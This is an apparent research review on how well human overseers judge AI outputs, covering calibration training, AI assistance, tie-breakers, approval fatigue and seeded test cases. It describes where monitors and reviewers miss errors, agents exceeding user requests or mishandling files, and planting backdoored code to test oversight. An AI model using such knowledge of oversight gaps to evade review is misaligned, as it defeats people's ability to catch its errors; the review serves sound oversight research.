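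The researchers showed everyone output from the same image-recognition model, which was about 94% accurate, but in one of three forms. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy because its developers had trained it on people's probability judgements. Another group saw recalibrated probabilities, which were at most 10% or at least 90% for more than four fifths of the images. The last group saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

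Only the cautious display improved people's calibration. The group that saw it reduced its calibration error from 0.063 to 0.041, close to the display's own 0.036. In the other two groups, the error hardly changed from about 0.065, although the recalibrated display's error was only 0.005. The novices' judgements were far too extreme to begin with, and an AI whose high confidence was justified gave them no example of the caution they needed.

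In the linear-in-log-odds model, the slope needed to correct the cautious group's probabilities rose from 0.29 to 0.55, where 1 means no correction is needed. A cell that a typical participant gave a 5% chance of being a blast really had about a 30% chance with the earlier slope and about a 17% chance with the later one. That is a large improvement, but someone who wanted to flag every cell with at least a 10% chance would still have missed such cells.

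Resolution rose by 0.010 in the cautious group, not reliably more than in the other groups. Accuracy rose by three or four percentage points in all three groups. The researchers therefore asked whether people had learned which cells were hard to classify or had just become less certain about every cell.

They used Blackwell informativeness as their criterion. Suppose a novice gives half the cells a 90% chance of being blasts and the rest 10%, when the true frequencies are 70% and 30%. If she learns to say 70% and 30%, her calibration is perfect, but recalibrating her old answers would have produced the same numbers. Now suppose she also learns to divide the cells she used to call 90% into clear cases, of which 85% are blasts, and doubtful ones, of which 55% are. After recalibration, her probabilities are more spread out but have the same average. Someone who acts only on probabilities above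 60% can now leave the doubtful cells alone, which was impossible when they were mixed with the clear ones.

If one set of calibrated probabilities spreads out another in this way, it is more informative in Blackwell's sense and supports decisions at least as good at every threshold. A comparison of resolution doesn't guarantee this. Reviewers C and D had equal resolution, but C was better at one threshold and D at another.

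The researchers recalibrated the judgements participants made before and after seeing the AI, then compared their spread. The spread was very slightly larger afterwards in all three groups, with no obvious advantage for those who had seen probabilities. The participants had learned the AI's general level of certainty, but not which cells warranted more certainty. This comparison was exploratory and relied on inspecting graphs, but it agrees with the results for resolution and accuracy.

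The experiment tested novices on one visual task in a single session, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts or whether experienced overseers would benefit. Half the cells were blasts, and the participants knew it. If only one output in twenty were bad, a display that pulled every probability towards 50% could teach people to suspect far too many outputs.

### Why outcomes alone often teach little

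The blood-cell participants learned the correct answers for 100 cells before they saw the AI, but their probabilities were still too extreme. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right, and few people have the kind of records that let weather forecasters compare many forecasts with what happened.

Stone and Opel suggest that seeing the outcomes improves people's calibration when it gives them an accurate idea of how well they are doing. In one experiment they cite, people tried five practice questions that looked easy but weren't. Those who learned the answers were surprised by how badly they had done, and their overconfidence on later questions disappeared. In another, feedback on a vocabulary test increased overconfidence, presumably because people thought they were doing better than they were.

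Training with feedback can also worsen calibration. Juslin found that it made people more underconfident when they judged one sensory stimulus at a time, but made little difference when they compared two. In a review of many studies, Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback about work in general improved performance on average but reduced it in more than a third of cases.

Discrimination is hard to train because reviewers who learn an outcome don't learn which cue should have alerted them to it. A reviewer who finds out that a code change was faulty may blame its length, its author or the file it modified. She can work out which one mattered only if she sees enough cases and the relevant cue is visible in them.

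People can learn a good deal from outcomes when those conditions hold. In *Humans Can Learn to Detect AI-Generated Texts, or at Least Learn When They Can't*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o. Participants who learned the answer after each pair became more accurate and better calibrated. Those who learned the answers only at the end made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. Many people had started with false ideas about how AI writes, and immediate answers gave them a chance to correct these.

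But an overseer usually sees one output at a time, and practice at comparing outputs may not carry over. Szalma (1997) describes an experiment by Becker, Warm and Dember on watching for rare signals. Some people compared two things shown together, while others judged each one against a standard in memory. Training with feedback on the comparison task did not transfer to the memory task. Training on the memory task helped somewhat with the comparison task, but much less than training on the comparison task itself. A company should therefore train reviewers on outputs presented the way they will see them at work.

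### Teaching people what to look for

With direct instruction, people don't have to discover the cues themselves. Stone and Opel review an earlier experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which people studied samples of European and American handwriting and then identified 71% of new samples correctly. People with no training identified 51%, which is close to guessing. Training also improved calibration, but probably only because it made the task easier, since people tend to be overconfident about hard questions and much less so about moderately difficult ones.

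Similar instruction helps people detect synthetic images. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) taught people to look for the errors that image generators make. Both ordinary participants and people with exceptional memories for faces improved, by similar amounts. Without training, the ordinary participants did worse than chance, because AI-generated faces often look more real than photographs. They may have noticed real differences between the images but mistaken signs of a generated face for signs of a real one. If so, a short lesson could help a great deal.

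Neither the experiments with these faces nor those with the Czech texts tested whether people can find mistakes. An AI's text may be entirely correct, and learning to recognise its style won't help a reader spot a wrong dose. The cues can also go out of date. GPT-4o is far behind current models, and a lesson about malformed teeth or odd hair is useless once image generators stop producing them.

Instruction can also make people more consistent. Stone's *Training to Improve Judgmental Expertise by Using Decompositions of Judgment Accuracy Measures* describes an experiment with Youmans in which people estimated survey respondents' incomes from three cues: their education, the time they spent with relatives and their attitude to easy-listening music. Only education was useful. Participants already gave the cues nearly the right relative weights (a lens-model match of 0.98), but their consistency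 was 0.87.

Some participants then learned how strongly each cue was related to income. Their consistency rose by 0.10, compared with 0.03 for people who received no information. Learning only how they themselves had been weighting the cues did not help people in this way. When people received both kinds of information, their estimates also became less extreme, moving more than halfway towards the ideal spread. The task was simple, with three numerical cues, but the result suggests that a reviewer who knows the warning signs and applies them inconsistently may still benefit from being told how much each one matters.

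Forecasting tournaments provide evidence from more realistic questions. The US intelligence community sponsored several years of tournaments in which people gave probabilities for world events. Some forecasters received training in probabilistic reasoning, some worked in teams, and the organisers grouped the best performers together. All three methods improved accuracy. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) analysed how they did so.

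Their model divides forecasting errors into three sources. Bias means forecasts are too high or too low on average. Information is the variation in forecasts that tracks what actually happens, and too little of it causes errors. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome. They found that all three methods worked partly by reducing noise. The training was meant to teach people to reason better about probabilities, so one might have expected it to reduce mainly bias.

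Noise, such as a reviewer's inconsistency when she overlooks half the login changes, lowers resolution and also harms calibration. Suppose her evidence justifies a 40% suspicion for some outputs and 20% for others. If she is erratic, she will sometimes write 20% for outputs in the riskier group, so the outputs she marks 20% will be bad more than 20% of the time. Training that makes her more consistent improves both resolution and calibration, even if she learns nothing new about AI. Nobody can observe a forecaster's noise directly, so the exact division between information and noise depends on the model's statistical assumptions.

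### Training people to be suspicious

Many courses on misinformation and AI errors mostly teach people to be wary. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments on games that teach players the techniques used in misinformation. Players became more inclined to call news false, including true news, and did not get better at telling true news from false.

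Such a course can easily look like a success. In an invented example, an overseer with a d-prime of 1 reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are bad.

| | Bad outputs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15 | 63 |
| After training in suspicion (lower threshold) | 25 | 151 |
| After training in cues (d-prime of 1.5) | 25 | 63 |

Both courses raise the detection rate on bad outputs from 31% to 50%, so a trainer can tell them apart only by testing people on good outputs as well. The course in suspicion is still an improvement if a miss does more than about nine times as much harm as a false alarm, but a manager could get the same result by asking reviewers to flag more outputs.

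### Choosing the training

For Ana, one session with a chart of her own record may be enough, but she needs a new chart when the AI or the type of work changes. (Software could also make the correction for her.)

Ben should first have his lesson about the login code, with practice on real changes. He should get performance feedback afterwards, because the lesson may make him overconfident. Stone and Opel recommend combining this kind of lesson with performance feedback, although they did not test the combination.

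Better estimates did not improve the physicians' treatment of sore throats, and neither kind of feedback would help Chloe. Her manager should tell her to flag at 20% and then check that she does.

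## What can better tools change?

If Ben's screen hides which files a code change touches, adding the file names could help him catch bad changes that he now misses. Many other tools for overseers offer an AI's verdict, hide the AI's answer while a person judges, or correct and combine judgements afterwards. All of these can raise accuracy without making anyone better at telling bad outputs from good ones.

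### Evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested how much of an AI fact-checker's work people should see. Raters decided whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of this output, and one group worked unaided. The main comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident, where its verdicts were right 60.5% of the time.

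| What raters saw | Raters correct when the AI's verdict was right | Raters correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Reliably lower than unaided raters |

The quotations helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Each rating amounted to "accurate" or "inaccurate", so we can treat disagreeing with the AI as flagging its verdict and calculate a d-prime. The d-prime rises from about 0.85 without help to about 1.2 with the quotations, although these raters never saw the verdict they were in effect judging. Adding the reasoning and the verdict made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right.

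Picking out the relevant passage for raters helped. Search results without the selected quotations made no reliable difference, and neither did a "debate" display, in which raters saw one full argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't.

The benefit didn't last. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters later, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence now made raters worse. Perhaps they had learned to find the evidence themselves, in which case practice had replaced the tool. (Weaker raters may also have dropped out of the pool.)

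An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives reason to be wary of material that looks like evidence but isn't. They had five language models review restaurant recommendations, each of which either met all of a customer's criteria or broke one. When a recommendation broke one, the models were always shown a customer review that exposed the fault. The researchers varied the recommending assistant's account of its own checking. Some recommendations came with no account, and others came with a short summary or a step-by-step walkthrough. In the most elaborate version, the assistant also claimed to have rechecked the criterion that the bad recommendations broke.

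The AI overseers caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations whichever account they read. But they wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones with no account and 60% with a detailed one. In 1,000 recommendations, half of them bad, the detailed account would prevent about 7 misses and cause about 105 extra false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

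In about 60% of the false alarms, the overseer said it rejected the work because it couldn't tell which restaurant a piece of evidence described. Overseers stopped giving this reason once each customer review was labelled with the restaurant's name. With the most elaborate account, the labels cut false alarms from 96% to 65% in the worst-affected model, while the models still caught nearly all the bad recommendations. So the labels improved the overseers' judgement, but more detailed accounts still led three of the five models to reject more good work. The other two, both from Anthropic, were much less affected.

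We can't infer from these results how people would react, because Chen and colleagues tested no human overseers. In the chatbot experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more trusting. The errors in Chen and colleagues' experiment were also easy to find, so it can't show whether a persuasive account would hide a subtle error.

### Suggested answers

The obvious way to help someone who can't spot errors is to give her a second opinion from an AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two answers that a model, GPT-5-mini, considered most likely, with a short explanation of each. On 122 questions where the model had little confidence, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points when the model's own answer was right and 5.3 points, which could easily be chance,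 when it was wrong.

Xu and colleagues call this overreliance. But people did no worse than before when the model was wrong, so the result shows only that the suggestions did not reliably help in those cases. People also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on tasks closer to oversight, such as recognising unsafe plans and deceptive answers. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, and took the most common answer of three raters as the group's answer. Some raters worked without help, while others received one of two kinds of assistance.

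The first kind was a list of up to three answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short rationale. Shi and colleagues shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence so that raters wouldn't just pick the answer with the highest confidence. The second kind used Google's Gemini model to break the task into smaller questions. The model filled in the answers it was confident about, left the rest to the rater, and then combined all the answers into a final one for the rater to review.

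| Accuracy of the raters' group answer | Suggested answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Items the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Items the model got right | Up 7.3 points | Up 11.5 points |
| Unsafe plans | 89.7% → 81.2% | 89.7% → 84.9% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Out of every 1,000 unsafe plans, unaided groups would have let through 103, groups given suggested answers 188, and groups given the smaller questions 151. Assisted groups also raised fewer false alarms on safe plans. We would expect both changes if the assistance mainly made people less suspicious.

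We can estimate a d-prime by counting any answer that differs from the model's as a flag. With the smaller questions, d-prime barely changes, from about 0.4 to 0.45, so that tool seems mainly to have shifted how often people agreed with the model. With suggested answers, it falls from about 0.4 to 0.15. Both tools may have done more damage than these estimates suggest, because the calculation misses cases where a rater rejected the model's wrong answer but chose another wrong one, and unaided raters probably did that more often.

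The results from Shi and colleagues suggest why neither tool helped people find errors. On two of the task sets, they looked at cases where the model's favourite answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right. Only 11% and 16% of raters who chose from the list picked the right answer, worse than choosing at random. They couldn't see which answer the model preferred, so its rationale for the wrong answer may have been more convincing. The smaller questions were supposed to direct people to the parts the model was unsure of. But on a set of tasks about different cultures, the model had already filled in answers to 96% of the smaller questions, so raters were mostly reviewing its work.

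Breaking up a task can also leave out the question that matters. In the earlier study by Xu and colleagues, people had to judge whether an AI in a conversation was being deceptive. The model helping them divided one such task into questions about the gardening advice in the conversation, none of which addressed whether the AI was acting suspiciously. This kind of help didn't improve accuracy on any of the three sets of deception tasks. Shi and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by having the model state the overall aim and explain how each smaller question served it.

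The comparison between assisted and unassisted raters is observational. Shi and colleagues collected data for the conditions in separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. They also sorted the items using model answers that were not the exact advice raters saw. On two task sets, the model answering alone could search the web, but the assistants could not. This may partly explain why suggested answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a set of questions about bias.

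Even so, both forms of assistance reduced accuracy by the same large amount where the model was wrong, and Jain and colleagues found a similar drop when they added a verdict to the evidence. An overseer with poor resolution who receives a verdict may therefore become more accurate overall while missing more of the AI's errors.

### Independent judgements and a tie-breaker

An organisation can also use an AI's judgement without showing it to the person. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

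This differs from asking someone to judge first and then showing her the AI's answer, which didn't improve accuracy in the heart-sound trial. People in that trial could still abandon a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's answer, which the first person can't do here.

Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure with more than 41,000 judgements from ten existing datasets, which covered skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake videos, news headlines, rearrest predictions and online reviews. They combined unaided people's answers in every possible pair and compared the results with the answers of people who had received the AI's advice. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

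To explain this, they used a model with four quantities. Let h be a person's accuracy and a the AI's. When the two disagree, let f be the share of correct AI advice that people follow and w the share of wrong advice that they follow. Then, if errors are independent,

Accuracy with a tie-breaker = ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a

Accuracy with advice = ha + h(1 − a)(1 − w) + (1 − h)af

The first term in both equations covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The other terms cover disagreements, which the tie-breaker settles correctly with probability h. With advice, the result depends on the rates f and w, which can be used to calculate a d-prime for telling good advice from bad.

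If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the tie-breaker procedure is right 82.6% of the time. Across the ten datasets, when advice contradicted people, they followed it 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% of the time if it was wrong. At those rates, people with AI advice would be right 75.4% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone.

Advice can do better than the tie-breaker procedure when people are good at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Someone who followed 90% of the correct advice and 50% of the wrong advice would be right 84.6% of the time. Advice also does better when people judge poorly and know it. If people are right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, the tie-breaker procedure is right only about 70% of the time, while someone who always followed the AI would be right 87% of the time. Berger and colleagues found something like this in the data on fake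 hotel reviews, where unaided people were barely better than chance. In their 16 comparisons with AI advice that came with an explanation, the tie-breaker procedure did better in 11, about equally well in two and worse in three. Those three all involved the hotel reviews.

Berger and colleagues say advice does worse because people can't tell correct advice from wrong advice well enough, and because they follow too little of it. From their figures, the second reason seems to account for most of the difference.

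| When the first person and the AI disagreed | AI right | AI wrong | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advised person switched to the AI's answer | 34% | 20% | 0.43 |
| Tie-breaker sided with the AI | 71% | 53% | 0.48 |

The d-prime values, calculated here from the pooled rates, are nearly the same, so tie-breakers were hardly better than advised people at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They sided with the AI far more often, and the AI was usually right.

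When the AI was wrong, the tie-breaker procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people who were given advice, which matters a great deal to an overseer whose job is to stop the AI's errors. The procedure was better overall only because the AI was right in 77% of cases. Giving people advice is the better policy if accepting a wrong answer does more than about two or three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The published estimates don't allow a more exact figure.

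The procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Since most cases don't reach that person, she can be a scarce expert. Berger and colleagues estimated that, in five of the datasets, the least accurate third of people gained 17 points more from having a top performer break ties than from receiving the AI's advice.

### Recalibrating and pooling by software

Software can correct Ana's probabilities without changing her screen. Xu and colleagues recalibrated the stated confidence of both people and the AI using isotonic regression, which fits the stated numbers to the observed frequencies without reversing the order of any two judgements. They fitted the correction on 40% of the items and tested it on the rest.

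Calibrated confidence could be very useful if it showed when to rely on a person and when on an AI. Shi and colleagues calculated that a perfect selector, which used the right answer whenever either the unaided raters or Sonnet had it, would be right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But real selection rules captured almost none of this gain. Across 260 combinations of task set, confidence measure, correction and model, even the rule that did best on the test items averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

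Recalibration lowered the calibration error of the confidence scores but did not consistently improve how well they distinguished wrong answers from right ones. The ROC area was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's, and 0.64 for agreement among the human raters. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the AI's confidence had a ROC area of about 0.5 on the deception tasks, which is no better than guessing.

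Even the improvement in calibration came partly from averaging across task sets. When Shi and colleagues looked at each task set separately, stated confidence still differed from actual accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points on average. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of factual questions and 50% of questions about deception, with equal numbers of each, and always says it is 95% confident. Recalibrating on the whole set lowers the 95% to 70%, which matches the AI's overall accuracy but is 20 points too low for the factual questions and 20 points too high for the deception questions. A team that reviews both code and medical answers should therefore fit a separate correction for each, although each correction will be based on fewer past cases.

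Using an AI's confidence to decide which cases go to people can work when that confidence is informative. Jain and colleagues used the AI fact-checker's verdict when it was confident and a majority vote of human raters when it wasn't. This method was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone, and showing the raters the quotations raised it to 91.3%. On the sentences that went to people, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%, so the AI's low confidence identified cases where people could do better.

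Pooling several reviewers' judgments reduces inconsistency. In the same study, the majority answer of about five or six raters was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 75.1% for one rater. If their errors had been independent, the majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time, but people tended to misjudge the same sentences. Pooling can't remove a misunderstanding that all the reviewers share. If ten reviewers all judged as Ben does, their pooled estimate would still give every code change a 5% chance of being bad. In the study by Xu and colleagues, majority voting raised overall accuracy from 43.5% to 49.9% but didn't improve it on a set of tasks about hidden sabotage.

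The rule for combining judgements also matters. The inconsistent reviewer overlooks a random half of the login changes and so catches only 20 of the 40 bad ones. Three such reviewers who overlook different changes do no better if the team averages their probabilities and flags at 20%, because a login change that only one of them notices averages 14% and gets through. But an average of 14% occurs only for login changes, and 40% of those are bad. So if the software recalibrates the averages too, the team flags every login change that at least one reviewer noticed and catches 35 of the 40 bad ones. It also raises about 53 false alarms, compared with 30 for one reviewer.

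Pooling raters' votes can distort comparisons between tools when the groups differ in size. In one of their task sets, Shi and colleagues at first had about seven unassisted raters per question but only about three assisted ones. The larger groups were more accurate only because more people had voted, which made the assistance look harmful when it wasn't. The researchers removed the extra ratings from their final analysis.

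### Approval prompts and worn-out overseers

Many AI agents stop and ask the user before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that constant clicking leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners also say they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry.

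Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to pursue her own goal while checking a long, fast stream of the agent's actions, so she relies on quick impressions. Because the agent does the work, she gets less practice at the skills she needs to judge it. Developers may then train the agent on her approvals, which could reward plans that are easy to approve without careful checking. Mitchell and colleagues present this last step as a risk, not as something they have observed.

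Their paper bases its argument on earlier research and contains no new experiment. It draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation erodes the skills operators need when the automation fails, and on later studies of automation. More recent evidence includes an observational study of doctors' skills after they began using AI in colonoscopies, brain recordings of people writing essays with a chatbot, and users' own accounts of losing concentration. One of the few studies of people supervising agents, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), had 17 participants, 12 from the same company, who gave their agents fairly small tasks. This evidence makes the argument plausible, but measuring the same overseers' misses and false alarms before and after months of supervising agents would provide stronger evidence.

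Like time pressure, fatigue could lower discrimination, raise the threshold or both. The approval rate alone can't show which has happened, or even whether anything is wrong. Anthropic says that users approve 97% of prompts, but a perfect overseer would approve 99% if 1% of an agent's requests were bad.

Some approval prompts don't give even an alert expert enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it gave a command without its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the user can't tell from it what the script will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that an action may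 be impossible to judge by itself, because steps that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Showing the likely effects and the preceding steps would address these problems of fidelity better than warning users to pay attention.

In other cases the overseers are active but check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents, ran tests and inspected the results. They never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. They already had the means to test the work but needed to know which test to run. They could learn this from a lesson or from software that suggests the test.

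*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a reviewer who tires to argue that sending her more alerts can make a system less safe. Reducing the number of prompts seems an obvious way to limit fatigue, but the one experiment that did this with real people had a disappointing result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action. A second group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, with the options "allow", "ask" and "never". In a third group, a model reviewed each action automatically.

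The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, yet people with rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than people who approved everything one by one. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. A single session of 18 actions is probably too short to cause much fatigue, and the groups differed in more than the number of prompts. But the result does show that asking people less often doesn't by itself make them more discerning when they are asked.

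Anthropic has made automated review the default for many users of its coding agent. The company reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that this review matched or outperformed human approval in red-teaming, outside penetration tests and an analysis of real sessions. In Yan's experiment, the share of excessive actions blocked was about 6 percentage points lower with a different automated reviewer than with people who were asked to approve each action, but the difference was well within the uncertainty of the results. Automated review may prevent more harm than a tired user does, but it replaces the user's judgement instead of improving it.

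Mitchell and colleagues accept that better interfaces are part of the answer, and suggest grouping related actions for review and requiring explicit confirmation only where the consequences are serious. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and overseers who don't benefit from approving the work. A software developer can't provide most of these, so even a tool that fits the overseer's needs may fail if her employer rewards speed.

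### Which tools raise discrimination?

An overseer with poor resolution needs a new tool when they lack information that the tool can supply. The evidence is much less favourable to tools that supply a conclusion.

| Change | Effect on discrimination | Effect on reliance or threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Selected quotations without a verdict | Raised it until raters gained practice | Little |
| Labels linking evidence to its subject | Raised it in AI overseers; untested in people | Fewer rejections |
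| Suggested answers or a verdict | No clear gain, possibly a loss | More agreement with the AI, right or wrong |
| Longer accounts of the AI's checking | Little | More false alarms from some AI overseers |
| Independent judgements with a tie-breaker | Little | More use of the AI's answers |
| Recalibration | None | Changes which outputs cross a fixed threshold |
| Pooling reviewers | Raises the group's, unless they share the same errors | Depends on the rule for combining them |
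| Fewer approval prompts | Unknown | Unknown; one design blocked less overreach |

A tool that doesn't improve discrimination can still help an overseer like Ana or Chloe, whose errors have a different cause. A second AI's verdict might make Ben more accurate without making him any better at noticing when that AI is wrong.

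## How can the diagnosis be run when misbehaviour is rare?

In the worked examples so far, 5% or 10% of outputs were usually bad and somebody knew which ones. An organisation that examines its own overseers may have a much lower base rate and no list of right answers. It can still run the diagnosis in six steps:

1. Before anyone knows the answer, the overseer states the probability that each output is bad and decides separately whether to flag it.
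2. Someone else finds out whether the output was bad, without seeing the overseer's probability or decision.
3. The organisation calculates calibration error, resolution and d-prime, with a margin of error for each.
4. It fits a recalibration to half the cases and tests it on the other half.
5. It compares the overseer's flags with her recalibrated probabilities and the threshold it wants her to use.
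6. If resolution is low, it changes the information overseers see and measures again.

The scale in the first step needs fine divisions at the low end. When 1% of outputs are bad, 0.5% and 4% are very different judgements, but an overseer who can only choose multiples of ten has to report both as 0%.

In the second step, even a low rate of labelling mistakes can distort the result. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are bad, and the person labelling them wrongly marks 1% of the good ones as bad. That adds about 10 false labels to the 10 true ones. An overseer who catches 8 of the 10 bad outputs, and flags 5% of the good ones, would then seem to catch only about 43% of the bad outputs. A second person should therefore recheck every output labelled bad, which takes little work because there are so few.

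### Too few bad outputs

At a base rate of 1%, uncertainty is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Resolution can't exceed uncertainty, so even a perfect overseer's resolution is only 0.0099, less than a quarter of Reviewer A's when 10% of outputs were bad. Dividing resolution by uncertainty gives a share between 0 and 1, which is easier to interpret.

This share still depends on the base rate. Reviewer A's share fell from a half to a tenth when bad outputs became ten times rarer, although her d-prime stayed at 2.8. D-prime is therefore better for comparing teams or months with different base rates. However, it is infinite for an overseer who catches every bad case, which is more likely to happen in a small sample. A common fix replaces a catch rate of 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of bad cases. A perfect record then counts as 95% with 10 bad cases and 99.5% with 100, so the same overseer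 gets a higher d-prime in the larger test.

Sampling error is a bigger problem. A thousand outputs at this base rate contain about 10 bad ones. If the overseer catches 5, her catch rate is 50%, give or take 31 percentage points, so she might be catching anywhere from a fifth to four fifths of the misbehaviour. With 100 bad outputs, the margin shrinks to about 10 points. If she also flags 5% of good outputs, her estimated d-prime is 1.6 ± 0.8 with 10 bad outputs and 1.6 ± 0.3 with 100. Finding 100 naturally occurring bad outputs would mean verifying about 10,000 outputs.

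### Seeded cases and the base rate

When real misbehaviour is rare, an organisation can test the overseer with seeded cases, which are outputs with known answers placed among ordinary work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this for companies whose AI agents do AI research. The companies would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and report the share that neither the AI monitors nor the staff catch.

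That share measures the whole system, so it doesn't show which part failed. If the monitors send 60% of the planted flaws to human reviewers and the reviewers catch 70% of those, 58% of the planted flaws get through. Even if the reviewers caught every flaw they were sent, 40% would still get through. To diagnose its reviewers, a company has to record which flaws reached them.

Seeding also raises the base rate. If 1% of ordinary outputs are bad, adding 100 bad outputs to 1,000 ordinary ones raises the rate to 10%, and adding them to 10,000 raises it to 2%. Probabilities from a heavily seeded test don't apply to ordinary work without a correction.

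Suppose 20% of the outputs in a test are bad, and of the outputs the overseer rates 60% likely to be bad, 60% are. Before she looks, the odds of a bad output are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Among the outputs she rates 60%, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so what she sees multiplies the odds by six. At work, where 1% of outputs are bad, the odds start at 1 to 99. The same evidence raises them to 6 to 99, a probability of about 5.7%.

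The threshold shifts in the same way. If the organisation wants her to flag at 10% in ordinary work, the same strength of evidence corresponds to 73% in the test. If she sensibly flags at 10% in both places, she needs much weaker evidence in the test and will flag a larger share of the good outputs there. A manager who expects the same share at work will wrongly conclude that she has become reluctant to flag.

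Seeding can also make a well-calibrated overseer appear to underestimate the risk tenfold. If she doesn't know about the seeding, she might give a 5.7% chance of being bad, which is right for ordinary work, to outputs that are bad 60% of the time in the test. The organisation has to tell her the test's base rate or correct her results for it before it judges her calibration.

### Does rarity make people miss more?

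People miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when targets were present half the time, 16% when they were present 10% of the time, and 30% when they were present 1% of the time.

The rarity of each kind of target also affects how often people miss it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An AI system whose outputs are bad 1% of the time may go wrong in dozens of different ways, each far rarer than 1%.

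The best workplace test comes from breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. They gave each one a fictitious name and record and kept it out of official reports. Fourteen radiologists saw about eight of these cases each, and none reported recognising one as planted. The added cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory, where the share with cancer was 50%.

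| | At work, about 1% with cancer | In the laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d-prime | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Criterion | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The last two rows, calculated here from the published rates, suggest that radiologists demanded more evidence at work than in the laboratory. The criterion was higher at work by about three standard errors, if the readings are independent. D-prime was lower by about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed at work, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the signs were visible. But as Evans and colleagues acknowledge, the clinic and the laboratory differ in more than the rate of cancer.

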